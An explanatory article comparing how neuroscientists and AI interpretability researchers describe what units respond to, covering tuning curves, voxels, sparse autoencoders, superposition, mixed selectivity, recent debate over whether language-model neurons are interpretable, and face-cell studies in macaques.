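# Describing what brain cells and AI network units respond to in a shared vocabulary

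## What it means to describe a neuron or a network unit

Brains and artificial neural networks both produce complicated behaviour from many simple parts, and researchers in both fields try to describe what those parts respond to. A neuroscientist may report that a cell in a cat's visual cortex responds to vertical edges. An interpretability researcher, who studies what goes on inside trained AI models, may report the same of an artificial neuron in an image classifier. Showing that the cat and the classifier handle edges in the same way would take much more evidence than these matching descriptions.

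A *unit* is the thing a researcher describes. It may be a biological neuron, a small block of brain tissue in a scan, an artificial neuron, or a direction in activity space, meaning a fixed weighted combination of many neurons. A unit's *selectivity*, or tuning, is the pattern of which stimuli raise its response and which lower it. A *description* states what the unit responds to, in words or in some other agreed form. A *shared vocabulary* is a set of terms or features that researchers can use to describe and compare units from both brains and AI networks.

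### Spikes, voxels and activations

Most neurons signal with spikes, electrical pulses that last about a millisecond. A fine electrode next to a cell picks up its spikes, and researchers usually take the number of spikes per second as the cell's response. Calcium imaging is slower but covers more cells. The neurons carry a protein that glows more brightly when they are active, and a microscope films the glow. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) cites a recording of up to a million mouse neurons at once, which is still a small fraction of a mouse brain.

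Surgeons rarely put electrodes into healthy human brains, so much of the human data comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks the changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. The scan divides the brain into small volumes called *voxels*. Each voxel's signal averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons, as Mineault and colleagues note, so "this voxel responds to faces" describes their combined activity. It could be true because most of the neurons respond a little or because a few respond a lot.

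The response of an artificial neuron is a number, its *activation*, which the network computes as

a = f(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of inputs. In the first layer of an image model, these are the brightness values of the pixels in a small patch. Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and w · x is the sum of each input times its weight. The function f is simple and nonlinear. A common choice, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

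A researcher can read every activation in a network exactly, for any input, but a neuron in an animal's brain will usually fire a different number of spikes when the same image is shown twice. No model that works from the image alone can predict both counts. The *noise ceiling* is the best prediction score a model can reach given that variation. A score of 0.5 may therefore be close to the ceiling for a neuron whose responses vary a lot, but poor for one that responds consistently.

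### An edge detector in a cat and in a model

In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were recording from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. They started with small circles of light and dark, but the cells did not respond. Hours into one recording, they slid a glass slide with a black dot into the instrument. *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this research, quotes Hubel as saying that "the cell went off like a machine gun". The cell was responding to the thin line of shadow that the slide's edge swept across the retina, and the dot had little to do with it. In *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1959) observed that the light patterns that best drive units at one stage of the visual pathway may not be the best ones at the next.

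Their method became the model for measuring selectivity. *Beyond Rehabilitation of Acuity, Ocular Alignment, and Binocularity in Infantile Strabismus* recounts how they projected a light or dark bar on a screen in front of the animal, adjusted the bar's size and contrast, and tested each eye in turn. A cell's receptive field is the region of visual space in which a stimulus affects the cell. Rotating the bar within that region reveals the orientation the cell prefers, and a plot of response against orientation is a *tuning curve*. Simple cells respond only when a stimulus has the right orientation and is in the right place, while complex cells respond to their preferred orientation anywhere in the receptive field.

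An artificial unit that detects vertical edges is easy to build by hand. Its input is a patch of three by three pixels, with brightness 1 for white and 0 for black. Its weights are +1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and −1 down the right, and b is zero. A patch that is white on the left and black on the right gives a sum of 3. A uniform patch or a horizontal edge gives 0, because the two sides cancel. The reversed edge, with black on the left, gives −3, which ReLU turns into 0. In practice, training sets the weights, and the first layers of trained image models usually contain many filters of roughly this kind.

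Interpretability researchers later studied deeper units much as Hubel and Wiesel had studied cells. Mineault and colleagues describe this work on curve detectors in a large image classifier. The researchers generated images that maximised each unit's activation, collected the natural image patches that activated it most strongly, and plotted its tuning curves using artificial curves of controlled orientation and curvature. Finally, they wrote the weights of a small curve-detecting circuit by hand, a step with no easy equivalent in a cat's brain, and the circuit reproduced the main findings from the trained network.

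### Features, predictions and sparse codes

A *feature* is a property of the input that a system represents, whether in one unit or across several. Papers define the word differently. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, reserve it for the parts of a representation that cannot be broken down further. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, use it for a geometric structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and causally affects its expression. *Position* (2025), a paper on tools for finding unknown concepts, defines a feature as any single dimension of a layer's output. A unit that detects edges but whose output no later layer uses would be a feature under the definition in *Position* but not under the one in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Neuroscientists often cannot run the causal test, so they may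 be unable to complete a comparison that requires it.

An *encoding model* predicts a brain response from the stimulus. Typically it computes a set of features from each image and predicts the response as a weighted sum of them, with weights fitted to recorded responses. A decoding model predicts the features from the responses. A *digital twin* is an encoding model accurate enough to stand in for the recorded neurons when a researcher wants to test new stimuli. Tests on such a model are *in silico* (on a computer) rather than *in vivo* (in a living brain).

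A model can predict brain responses without describing in words what drives them. The most accurate encoding models of visual cortex are deep networks whose features are hard to put into words, and models limited to features that people can state are still less accurate in some areas. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) reports an automated search for a network built from interpretable image features. The search used fMRI data from five people who viewed 25,052 natural images, and the resulting network was tested on a separate dataset of four people. In early visual cortex, it predicted responses as well as AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. In ventral visual cortex, which supports object recognition, it scored 0.317, below AlexNet's 0.391 but above the 0.256 of the best earlier interpretable model.

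Many units are hard to describe in simple terms because they respond to several seemingly unrelated features. Neuroscientists call this *mixed selectivity* and AI researchers call it *polysemanticity*; Bereska and Gavves give the example of an artificial neuron that responds to both cats and cars. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) observe that neuroscientists credit mixed selectivity with making populations of neurons flexible and expressive, while interpretability researchers mostly regard it as an obstacle.

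One proposed explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. Overlap causes interference, which matters little if the features rarely occur together. Bereska and Gavves describe a toy demonstration in which a small network must compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. The network represents more of the five as each becomes rarer. Superposition would produce polysemantic neurons, but finding such neurons is not conclusive evidence of superposition, since Barez and colleagues cite work in which polysemanticity arose even though there were enough neurons for every feature.

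A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a network that tries to undo the mixing. It rewrites activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, and in its standard form training minimises

L = mean over h of [ ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁ ], where z = E(h) and ĥ = D(z)

Here h is the list of activations at one place in the original network for one input. The encoder E turns h into z, a list of feature strengths that is usually several times longer than h. The decoder D holds one direction per feature. It multiplies each direction by that feature's strength and adds up the results to give ĥ, a reconstruction of h. The term ‖h − ĥ‖² is the sum of its squared errors, and ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute feature strengths. The researcher chooses λ, a positive number that sets how much reconstruction accuracy to give up for sparsity.

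Training penalizes the sum of the feature strengths rather than the number of active features, because that number does not change when a strength changes slightly and so gives no information about how to adjust the strengths. However, penalizing the sum also reduces the strengths of features that are clearly present. Researchers usually fix the decoder directions at length one as well, because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction. Training does not label the resulting features, so a person or another model has to look at what activates each one and write a description.

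### How the methods moved between the fields

The idea behind the SAE came from neuroscience. Horace Barlow and David Field had proposed that brains represent information with only a few active elements at a time. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and Field looked for a set of basic image components such that any patch of a natural scene could be rebuilt from just a few of them. The components they found resembled the receptive fields of cells in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical stage of vision. *Position* recounts that engineers later trained SAEs on images, and that these also learned edges. By 2024 interpretability researchers were training SAEs on the internal activations of large language models.

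Researchers have since brought SAEs back to brain data. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) puts one inside a transformer (the kind of network behind today's language models) that was trained on calcium-imaging recordings. *BrainExplore* (2025) trains one on about 10,000 measured human fMRI responses and about 120,000 that an encoding model predicted from images. The measured and predicted responses go through separate encoders but share a decoder, so both are represented as combinations of the same components.

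These methods use nearly the same mathematics to decompose different things. Olshausen and Field decomposed images. A language-model SAE decomposes a network's activations, as does the SAE in *Beyond Black Boxes*, though that network models a brain. *BrainExplore* decomposes voxel patterns, most of them predicted by an encoding model, so its components could partly reflect that model. The results are all called features, but finding an "edge feature" with two of these methods is only a reason to look further.

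Other methods moved from neuroscience to AI with less change. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a network's activations, are essentially the multi-voxel pattern analysis that brain imagers already used. Representational similarity analysis, which compares systems by looking at which stimuli produce similar responses in each, also began with brain recordings. The table pairs terms from the two fields, based mainly on parallels drawn by Mineault and colleagues and by He and colleagues.

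| What the researcher does or finds | Neuroscience | AI interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Varies one stimulus property and plots the response | Tuning curve | Tuning curve, from parameterised inputs |
| Looks for the input that drives a unit hardest | Preferred stimulus | Maximising input |
| Finds one unit responding to unrelated features | Mixed selectivity | Polysemanticity |
| Reads a property from many units with a simple classifier | Pattern analysis, decoding | Linear probe |
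| Rewrites activity as a few active components | Sparse coding | Sparse autoencoder |
| Switches a unit off | Lesion, inactivation | Ablation |
| Pushes activity and watches behaviour | Microstimulation, optogenetics | Steering |

### Same description, same representation, same mechanism

Suppose researchers describe both a cell in a cat's brain and an artificial neuron as "vertical edge, bright on the left". This shared description concerns their responses to the stimuli tested. The claim that they represent the same feature concerns what those responses stand for in each system. The claim that they play the same role in a mechanism means that similar inputs drive them, they perform the same operation, and later stages use the result in the same way. Writers often move from one of these claims to the next, but each needs its own evidence.

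Knowing what a cell responds to is not enough to determine what it represents, even for Hubel and Wiesel's simple cell. Baker, Lange and colleagues point out in *Use and usability* (2026) that the cell could be representing an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects in the world, or a small element of a texture. If representing something only means carrying information about it, the cell plausibly represents all of these at once. A stricter notion requires the information to be relevant to the system's goals and in a format that later stages could use. The output of the retina, for instance, contains the information needed to identify an object, but a simple readout can extract it only after much further processing. The strictest notion requires that the system actually use the information.

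Baker and colleagues also imagine a brain area that responds to electrical outlets exactly as it responds to faces. On the loose notion of representation, the area represents "a face or something like one", so its response to outlets is not an error. If its function is to help identify people, it represents faces, and its response to outlets is an error. The recordings are the same on both readings. A unit with the same responses in a network trained to sort household objects might be described the same way without representing the same thing.

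Establishing whether a system uses information takes experiments. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which researchers could decode an object's category from broad stretches of the human visual system, but only some of those representations predicted how people categorised the object. Hu and colleagues also argue that even when switching off a unit changes behaviour, the result shows that the unit matters without showing what operation it performs.

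Units that fit the same description can have very different mechanisms, as the two edge detectors show. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that a simple cell gets its orientation preference from several earlier relay cells whose receptive fields lie along a line. *Artificial Visual System for Orientation Detection Based on Hubel–Wiesel Model* builds this scheme into an artificial system. The hand-made unit above has no relay cells and weights pixels directly, but its responses to bars could still closely match the cat cell's.

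A shared mechanism does not guarantee shared representations. Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, in which separately trained models learn the same algorithms but may encode them differently, from strong universality, in which their internal representations also converge. They find better support for the weak version. Their evidence comes from comparing artificial networks, which are much more similar to each other than to a brain.

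### What to hold constant

A researcher comparing two descriptions has to ask what differed besides the units. The most obvious possibility is the stimuli. If Hubel and Wiesel had tested only spots, they could have described an edge detector as unresponsive. Details of the display also matter. *Stimulus edges induce orientation tuning in superior colliculus* reports calcium imaging in a visual area of the mouse midbrain while the animals viewed moving stripes inside a large circular window. The window's border induced orientation preferences in neurons whose receptive fields lay along it. "Prefers horizontal" would be an accurate record of such a neuron's responses, but the shape of the window would partly explain them.

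The description of a unit also depends on how its response is measured. Before ReLU, the hand-made edge unit gives −3 to a reversed edge and 0 to a blank patch, so it is correct to say that the reversed edge suppresses it. After ReLU, it gives 0 to both and that description is false, though the unit itself hasn't changed. A neuron's firing rate can't fall below zero either, so a cell that is silent for two stimuli may still be suppressed by only one of them. The size of the unit, the number of repeats, the rule for turning responses into words and the test a description must pass can each make two systems look different or hide a real difference. Hu and colleagues therefore treat measurement choices as part of the evidence for any interpretation.

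Some of these differences will remain, since a voxel combines signals from many neurons at any scanner setting. The network is usually easier to adjust than the brain recordings. A researcher can average artificial units into voxel-sized groups, add noise to their activations, and show the model only the images that the animal or person saw.

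## Choosing between neurons, voxels and combined directions

Before writing "responds to cats", a researcher has to choose what the phrase will describe. In a brain, the choice is usually between single neurons and voxels. In a network, it is between single neurons and combined directions, which include the features an SAE learns.

A neuron is part of the brain or network itself, and it takes inputs and sends an output to other neurons whether or not anyone is recording. A voxel exists because the scanner divides the head into a grid, and shifting the grid by a millimetre would give different voxels for the same brain. An SAE feature depends on the researcher's settings as well as on the network, since a larger SAE or a stronger sparsity penalty would produce different features from the same activations. A face neuron, a face voxel and a face feature are therefore not equivalent, and a description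 can be true of one and false of the others even within a single brain or network.

### Two neurons and three categories

Suppose neuron A responds to cats and cars, and neuron B responds to cats and boats. The table gives their responses, along with their sum and difference.

| Stimulus | A | B | A + B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Car | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Boat | 0 | 6 | 6 | −6 |

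The sum A + B is much larger for cats than for cars or boats, even though A responds most strongly to cars and B to boats. Labelling each neuron by its strongest response would miss this preference for cats. A later neuron that added A and B and subtracted 8 would respond to cats but not to cars or boats. The difference, A − B, separates cars from boats and does not respond to cats. Two neurons can therefore represent three categories if later stages combine their responses in the right way.

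The arrangement fails on a picture of a car next to a boat. If the responses add, A and B each give 6, and their sum of 12 is more than a cat produces. The cat readout would then fire with no cat in view, which is an example of the interference that comes with superposition.

Whether A and B are better units than A + B and A − B depends partly on how the system is built. ReLU acts on each neuron separately. It would leave A and B unchanged, but if a network stored A − B in one neuron, ReLU would turn the boat's −6 into 0 and lose the difference between boats and cats. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls the axes a *privileged basis* when something in the architecture singles them out in this way, and argues that asking whether a neuron is interpretable only makes sense in such a basis. Biological neurons plausibly form a privileged basis, since each has its own firing threshold, but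 the edges of a voxel have no such significance for the brain. Even in a privileged basis, a neuron can respond to unrelated things, as A and B could each pass through a ReLU and still respond to both cats and vehicles.

### What pooling does to selectivity

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, point out that a voxel is already something like a linear combination of neurons. However, a neuron's location determines its weight, so a voxel adds up whichever neurons happen to lie inside it.

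Averaging across neurons can create selectivity. If half the neurons in a voxel behave like A and half like B, the average response is 5 for cats, 3 for cars and 3 for boats. The voxel would look cat-selective in a scan, even though none of its neurons responds most to cats.

Pooling can also hide selectivity. Suppose half the neurons respond to faces with a strength of 10 and to houses with a strength of 2, and the other half do the reverse. Every neuron has a strong preference, but the voxel's average response is 6 to both. Pooling can also hide a small group of selective neurons. If 1% of the neurons fire 50 extra spikes per second for faces and the rest respond equally to both, the average rises by only half a spike per second, which scanner noise could easily hide.

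How much of the neurons' preferences remains after averaging depends on whether neighbouring neurons have similar preferences. If 100,000 neurons each had an independent preference between faces and houses, with a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation of their average would be 1/√100,000, or about 0.003. If all of them had the same preference, the average would preserve it in full. Neighbouring neurons in the cortex often do have similar preferences. In a cat's primary visual cortex, for example, cells stacked in the same column prefer similar orientations.

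Most artificial layers don't arrange neurons by what they respond to, so two neurons with adjacent index numbers may have nothing in common. This complicates averaging artificial neurons into voxel-sized groups. If the groups are random, averaging will remove selectivity that would have survived among cortical neighbours. Grouping similarly tuned neurons preserves it, but then the researcher has largely decided in advance how selective the artificial voxels will be.

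### One interpretability measure for networks, monkeys and people

Klindt and colleagues made an early attempt to put all these units on one scale. They wanted to know whether combined directions are easier to interpret than single units, and whether the answer is the same in brains and networks. Their *interpretability index* needs no verbal description. It takes the M images that drive a unit hardest, with M = 5, and measures how alike they are:

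II(u) = (1/M) Σⱼ Σₖ sim(xⱼ, xₖ), with j and k each running from 1 to M

Here u is the direction, x₁ to x_M are its top images, and sim is a measure of image similarity. For a single neuron, u puts all its weight on that neuron. The paper describes the index as an average over pairs, which would mean dividing by M² rather than M, but with M fixed this only rescales the scores. A unit whose top images are five red cars scores higher than one whose top images are three cats and two cars.

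The result depends heavily on how similarity is measured. Klindt and colleagues tried average colour, category label (1 if two images share a label, 0 if they don't) and LPIPS, a perceptual measure that compares a trained image network's responses to the two images.

Klindt and colleagues checked the similarity measure LPIPS against people's choices in an earlier experiment, which had cost $12,000. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated an artificial neuron and nine that barely did, then chose which of two new images would also activate it strongly. Klindt and colleagues replaced the participant with a rule that picks the new image most similar, by LPIPS, to any of the nine strong ones. They compared the rule's choices with people's for neurons in a ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. They measured agreement by the area under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 is guessing and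 1 is perfect agreement. The AUC reached 0.71 in early layers, and agreement was weaker in later ones. This result is usable but not impressive, and the comparison tests LPIPS more directly than it tests the index.

The combined directions came from K-means clustering of the activations. K-means sorts the images into K groups whose members produce similar patterns across all the neurons, and the average pattern of each group serves as a direction. In an early layer of a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, 256 clusters scored higher than 256 neurons. The clusters' mean index was −0.0159 in arbitrary units, against −0.0188 for the best sparse autoencoder (SAE), which also scored higher than the neurons. Using 128 or 512 clusters instead made little difference.

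The clusters were also more predictable in the image-choice task, including in harder versions that used images that drew less extreme responses. Their advantage was largest when similarity was based on colour and smallest when it was based on category.

A second analysis looked for real cases of the A + B effect. Klindt and colleagues added the standardised responses of every pair of neurons in a layer and calculated

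Synergy(a, b) = II(a + b) − max[II(a), II(b)]

Most pairs had negative synergy, meaning that adding the neurons together made them harder to interpret. But a good fraction had positive synergy, including some pairs whose responses were uncorrelated. The neurons that were easiest to interpret gained the least from being combined with another.

They then ran the same analysis on two sets of macaque recordings. The first covered 449 sites in inferior temporal (IT) cortex, an object-recognition area that contains many face cells, while the animals viewed 447 faces and 932 other objects. The clusters included ones for faces, keyboard keys, round objects and written characters, and their advantage over single sites was at least as large as in the ResNet50. Clusters also outperformed single neurons in the second dataset, which covered the responses of 159 neurons from a face area to 2,100 greyscale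 images of human and monkey faces.

The second result contrasts with an earlier analysis of the same 159 neurons, which had concluded that individual cells encode separate, interpretable factors of a face. That analysis compared the cells with 400 models trained to describe faces using separate factors. Klindt and colleagues found that their clusters tended to match the factors better than single cells did.

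The human data came from eight people who each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 natural images in an fMRI scanner. In the one participant tested for interpretability, clusters of voxel activity were more interpretable than individual voxels in every brain area examined. Early visual areas tended to gain more on colour, and higher areas more on category. Clusters also matched better than voxels between people, and between two scanning sessions of the same person. Some of that stability may arise simply because a direction that combines many voxels averages out much of their noise.

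A control experiment by Klindt and colleagues weakens the case for their conclusion that the brain might use superposition as networks do. Even in untrained networks with random weights, the clusters were more interpretable than the neurons, so at least part of the gap in interpretability must come from the images or the method.

K-means groups images that produce similar activity. In any system where similar pictures produce similar activity, even a random one, the top images for a cluster will therefore tend to look alike, which raises the index. No untrained adult monkey cortex is available as a baseline, but a partial substitute would be to cluster the images by their pixels alone and see how much of the advantage remains. The human check also worked best in early layers, whereas IT cortex does late-stage object recognition. The study shows that the same procedure gives similar results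 in very different systems, but it can't establish that they share a coding strategy, because random networks give a similar result too.

### The dispute over single neurons

The case against single neurons arose separately in the two fields. In neuroscience, it draws on Rigotti and colleagues (2013), who analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys performing a memory task. As *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* explains, they showed that a population's activity has more dimensions when its neurons respond to nonlinear mixtures of conditions than when each responds to one condition or a linear mixture.

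A small example shows why the extra dimensions help. Let a be 0 or 1 depending on which picture a monkey saw, and b be 0 or 1 depending on which rule applies, and suppose the monkey should respond only when exactly one of them is 1. No weighted sum of a and b with a threshold can pick out those cases. Adding a neuron that computes a × b makes it possible, because a + b − 2ab equals 1 in those cases and 0 in the others. A neuron that computes a + b wouldn't help, because it adds nothing new to the weighted sum. The number of distinctions a simple readout can make grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so on this view mixed neurons are useful.

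It is less clear how common they are. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* describes populations in which each cell mixes variables in its own proportions, so the cells don't fall into natural categories that could be named. But *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity* reports only limited nonlinear mixing in prefrontal and parietal cortex, with more in the prefrontal area. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* found that when monkeys compared numbers, some prefrontal neurons were selective only for number, some only for the decision, and others combined the two.

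In AI, the argument started from neurons that seemed impossible to label. Anthropic (2023) described one in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4 could write short explanations that captured more than half the variance for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2 (1.7%). *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* attributed the difficulty to superposition and proposed learned directions as a way to overcome it.

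In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that the field had misread its own evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find some of the original examples of polysemantic neurons. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "neuron poles". From preliminary audits of the open language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

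Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixing to neurons growing offshoots as they learn. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron would think its inputs were unrelated. Cammarata also blames the design of InceptionV1, an early image classifier, for its famously messy last layer. After standard architectural improvements, with no change in size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

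The 90% figure is imprecise, as Cammarata acknowledges, because it depends on what counts as one thing and on how weak an activation the researcher still examines. It also depends on whether the two poles of a neuron are counted separately. A neuron that computed A − B from the table would have one pole for cars and one for boats, but a neuroscientist who treated the whole neuron as the unit would call it mixed.

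*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to the essay, tested a different Qwen model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations among its expert neurons, which the model uses selectively, raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents wrote descriptions of individual neurons, and a judge model used them to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. The comparison passages were random, so this was a fairly easy test. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

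In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap, both at Anthropic, looked at what a neuron contributes to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. The neurons belong to the transformer's MLP blocks, which sit in every layer and apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. A neuron's contribution to the output can be studied because the neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the *residual stream*, a running list of numbers that passes from layer to layer (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*).

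One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds both to a prompt about password-cracking software and to one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", as in John the Ripper and John the Evangelist, so its output is consistent even though its inputs look unrelated. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

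So the two sides often measured different things. The earlier work mostly collected the inputs that make a neuron fire, while Shone and Dunlap examined its output and Tigges and colleagues traced its role in the surrounding circuit. A neuron can respond to many unrelated inputs and still make one kind of contribution. The strength of its response can also distinguish those inputs. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that even neurons strongly tied to one concept respond to others, but that each concept tends to produce activations in its own range, with little overlap.

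The new position has critics. In November 2026, inneratom-ai's *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* measured how many neurons 23 open models need to keep active for each token (a word or piece of a word) to limit the rise in prediction error to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A complete account of how a large model handles one token could therefore require hundreds of thousands of neuron descriptions, however clear each of them is. These results don't refute the 90% estimate, which inneratom-ai has not yet tested.

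### Does the AI result carry over to the cortex?

Findings about artificial neurons apply to cortical neurons only to a limited extent. Shone and Dunlap could read a neuron's contribution in words because a language model outputs words. A cortical neuron sends its spikes to many other cells, and no list of tokens shows what the spikes mean there. For most recorded neurons, researchers know only which inputs they respond to, and artificial neurons looked messy when described that way. Cortical neurons have also been tested on far fewer inputs. Tigges and colleagues could examine a neuron's responses across a corpus of ten billion tokens, while the macaques in Klindt and colleagues' data saw one or two thousand images. With so few images, a cell that also responds to something rare could easily be mistaken for a specialist.

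"Mixed selectivity" and "polysemanticity" also do not always refer to the same thing, although the two fields treat them as counterparts. The prefrontal neurons that Rigotti and colleagues studied combined variables that the monkeys had to combine to do the task. A neuron that fires for one picture under one rule arguably has one function, whereas a neuron that fires for both cats and cars appears to have two. Cammarata could therefore be right about language models without contradicting Rigotti and colleagues.

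A more direct test is to compare the axes of different systems without labelling them. *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) found that representational axes were consistent between individuals, between artificial networks, and between brains and networks trained on the same kind of input, such as images. We would have no reason to expect the tuning of individual units to agree if any mixture of neurons were as good as any other.

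de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, ran a similar test on 12 language models. They took each unit in a target system, found the single model axis that correlated with it best, and checked the match on new stimuli. Then they randomly rotated the model's axes and tried again. Rotation keeps all the distances between activity patterns but changes what each axis measures, much as replacing A and B with their sum and difference does.

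In two sets of fMRI data from people reading sentences, rotation lowered the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 and from 0.071 to 0.052, and all 12 models showed the drop in both sets. The correlations are tiny, as one might expect when matching one axis to one noisy voxel, but the original axes clearly match voxels better than random ones do. Their correlations were still well below those of the best rotation that de Varda and colleagues could find. In sensory cortex and in image networks, the original axes come much closer to the best. However, de Varda and colleagues tested the residual stream, while Cammarata and Shone and Dunlap studied MLP neurons, where the function applied to each neuron gives the axes a special status from the start.

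*Contravariance Theory* (2026) suggests that such agreement can arise because the demands of a task force separate systems towards the same axes. The agreement needn't reflect any biological interest in the categories. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* notes that networks develop units selective for particular categories, even though they have no information about why faces or food matter in human life.

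These results support taking single neurons in sensory cortex seriously. They don't show that each neuron has a single function, because a privileged axis can still carry a mixture, as de Varda and colleagues stress. Cammarata's evidence mainly weakens the argument that the cortex probably uses superposition because artificial networks do.

### What speaks for each unit

Voxels suit claims about people and whole brain areas. fMRI covers the entire brain of a healthy volunteer, which electrodes can't do. For a fair comparison, researchers should match voxels with pooled groups of artificial neurons and report how they formed the groups. A match between a voxel and one artificial neuron is weak evidence of what any cell inside the voxel responds to.

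Single neurons are the better choice when the claim is about mechanism. In both brains and AI networks, a neuron affects other neurons, and researchers can often switch it off and see what changes. The practical case for avoiding neurons in AI networks has also weakened. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons give as sparse a basis as SAE features do. The main drawback of using single neurons is that an electrode in the brain samples a small and possibly unrepresentative set of cells.

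Combined directions suit questions about what information two systems carry, regardless of which cells carry it. They transferred between people better than voxels did in Klindt and colleagues' data, and researchers can learn one set of directions for a brain and a model together. But a clustering method or an SAE will return directions from almost anything, including a random network. A fair comparison would use the same method, images and number of directions on both sides, and would report an untrained network's score next to the trained network's. Even then, the system may never use a direction that ranks cats first. To show that a brain uses A + B, researchers would have to find a later stage that reads it, like the hypothetical neuron that adds the two and subtracts 8.

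## Presenting comparable stimuli to a brain and a network

A description can reflect only the stimuli a researcher tried. Running an artificial neuron on millions of images takes little more than computing time. Showing images to people is much slower, and the fMRI participants in Klindt and colleagues' data needed many sessions to see about 10,000 images.

The gap matters most for rare features. Suppose one natural image in 10,000 contains the feature that drives a unit most strongly. A random set of 10,000 images will contain one such image on average, and has a 37% chance of containing none. A set of 1.2 million will contain about 120. Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Letting the Neural Code Speak* that testing neurons with only hundreds or thousands of stimuli, as most studies do, may have led neuroscientists to underestimate how interpretable single neurons are. But a larger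 set can also show that a neuron or unit that seemed to respond to only one feature responds to a second.

### How a cell tuned to round shapes becomes a face cell

The firing rate of a hypothetical cell depends only on how round an object is. The cell fires 2 + 20 × roundness spikes per second, where roundness runs from 0 to 1. Faces score 0.8 and produce 18 spikes per second. Chairs and books score 0.1 and produce 4, while clocks and plates score 0.9 and produce 20.

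A researcher tests the cell with 20 faces and 60 other objects, only three of them round. The average response to the other objects is 4.8 spikes per second, and the average response to faces is 3.75 times as strong, which would pass a typical test for face selectivity. *Color Tuning of Face-Selective Neurons in Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex*, for example, counted a cell as face-selective if its response to faces was at least twice its response to bodies and fruits. If 30 of the 60 objects had been round, their average would have been 12 and the ratio 1.5, so the cell would have failed. In the first test, each of the three round objects drew a stronger response than any face, but a researcher could easily dismiss three pictures out of 80 as noise.

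Vinken, Prince and colleagues (2023), in *The neural code for “face cells” is not face-specific*, analysed responses to hundreds of objects from cells in and around the face patches of macaques, the clusters in inferotemporal cortex where face cells are common. The cells responded to non-face objects in a graded way, and these responses predicted how strongly each cell preferred faces. They also gave information about the cell's tuning that its responses to faces did not. Colour and simple shape properties did not predict the relationship, so roundness is too simple an explanation for real face cells.

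Pictures of objects that look like faces are a harder test. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* found that face cells' selectivity for such pictures came mostly from the parts that people see as eyes. Seen alone, one of these parts might look like an egg yolk. Human recordings fit the usual "face" label better. *The neural basis of face pareidolia with human intracerebral recordings* found that only 162 of 753 face-selective electrode sites also responded selectively to face-like objects.

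A newer study complicates the argument that face cells use a general code for objects. In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) showed macaques 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects. They described each image with 60 features taken from AlexNet. For each face cell, they found the direction in this feature space along which its response rose, once using only the faces and once using only the other objects. A cell with a single fixed tuning should give the same direction both times, but the two directions were uncorrelated.

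Timing explained much of the difference. When Shi and colleagues repeated the analysis in 20-millisecond windows, the directions agreed between about 50 and 100 milliseconds after an image appeared, and then diverged. In one face patch, 62% of cells clearly reversed their tuning to faces along the two main dimensions, but tuning to objects did not reverse. The early response fits the general code that Vinken and colleagues' results support, while the later response requires a face-specific one. A cell's preference therefore depends on whether the image shows a face or an object, and on whether the response is measured in the first or second tenth of a second.

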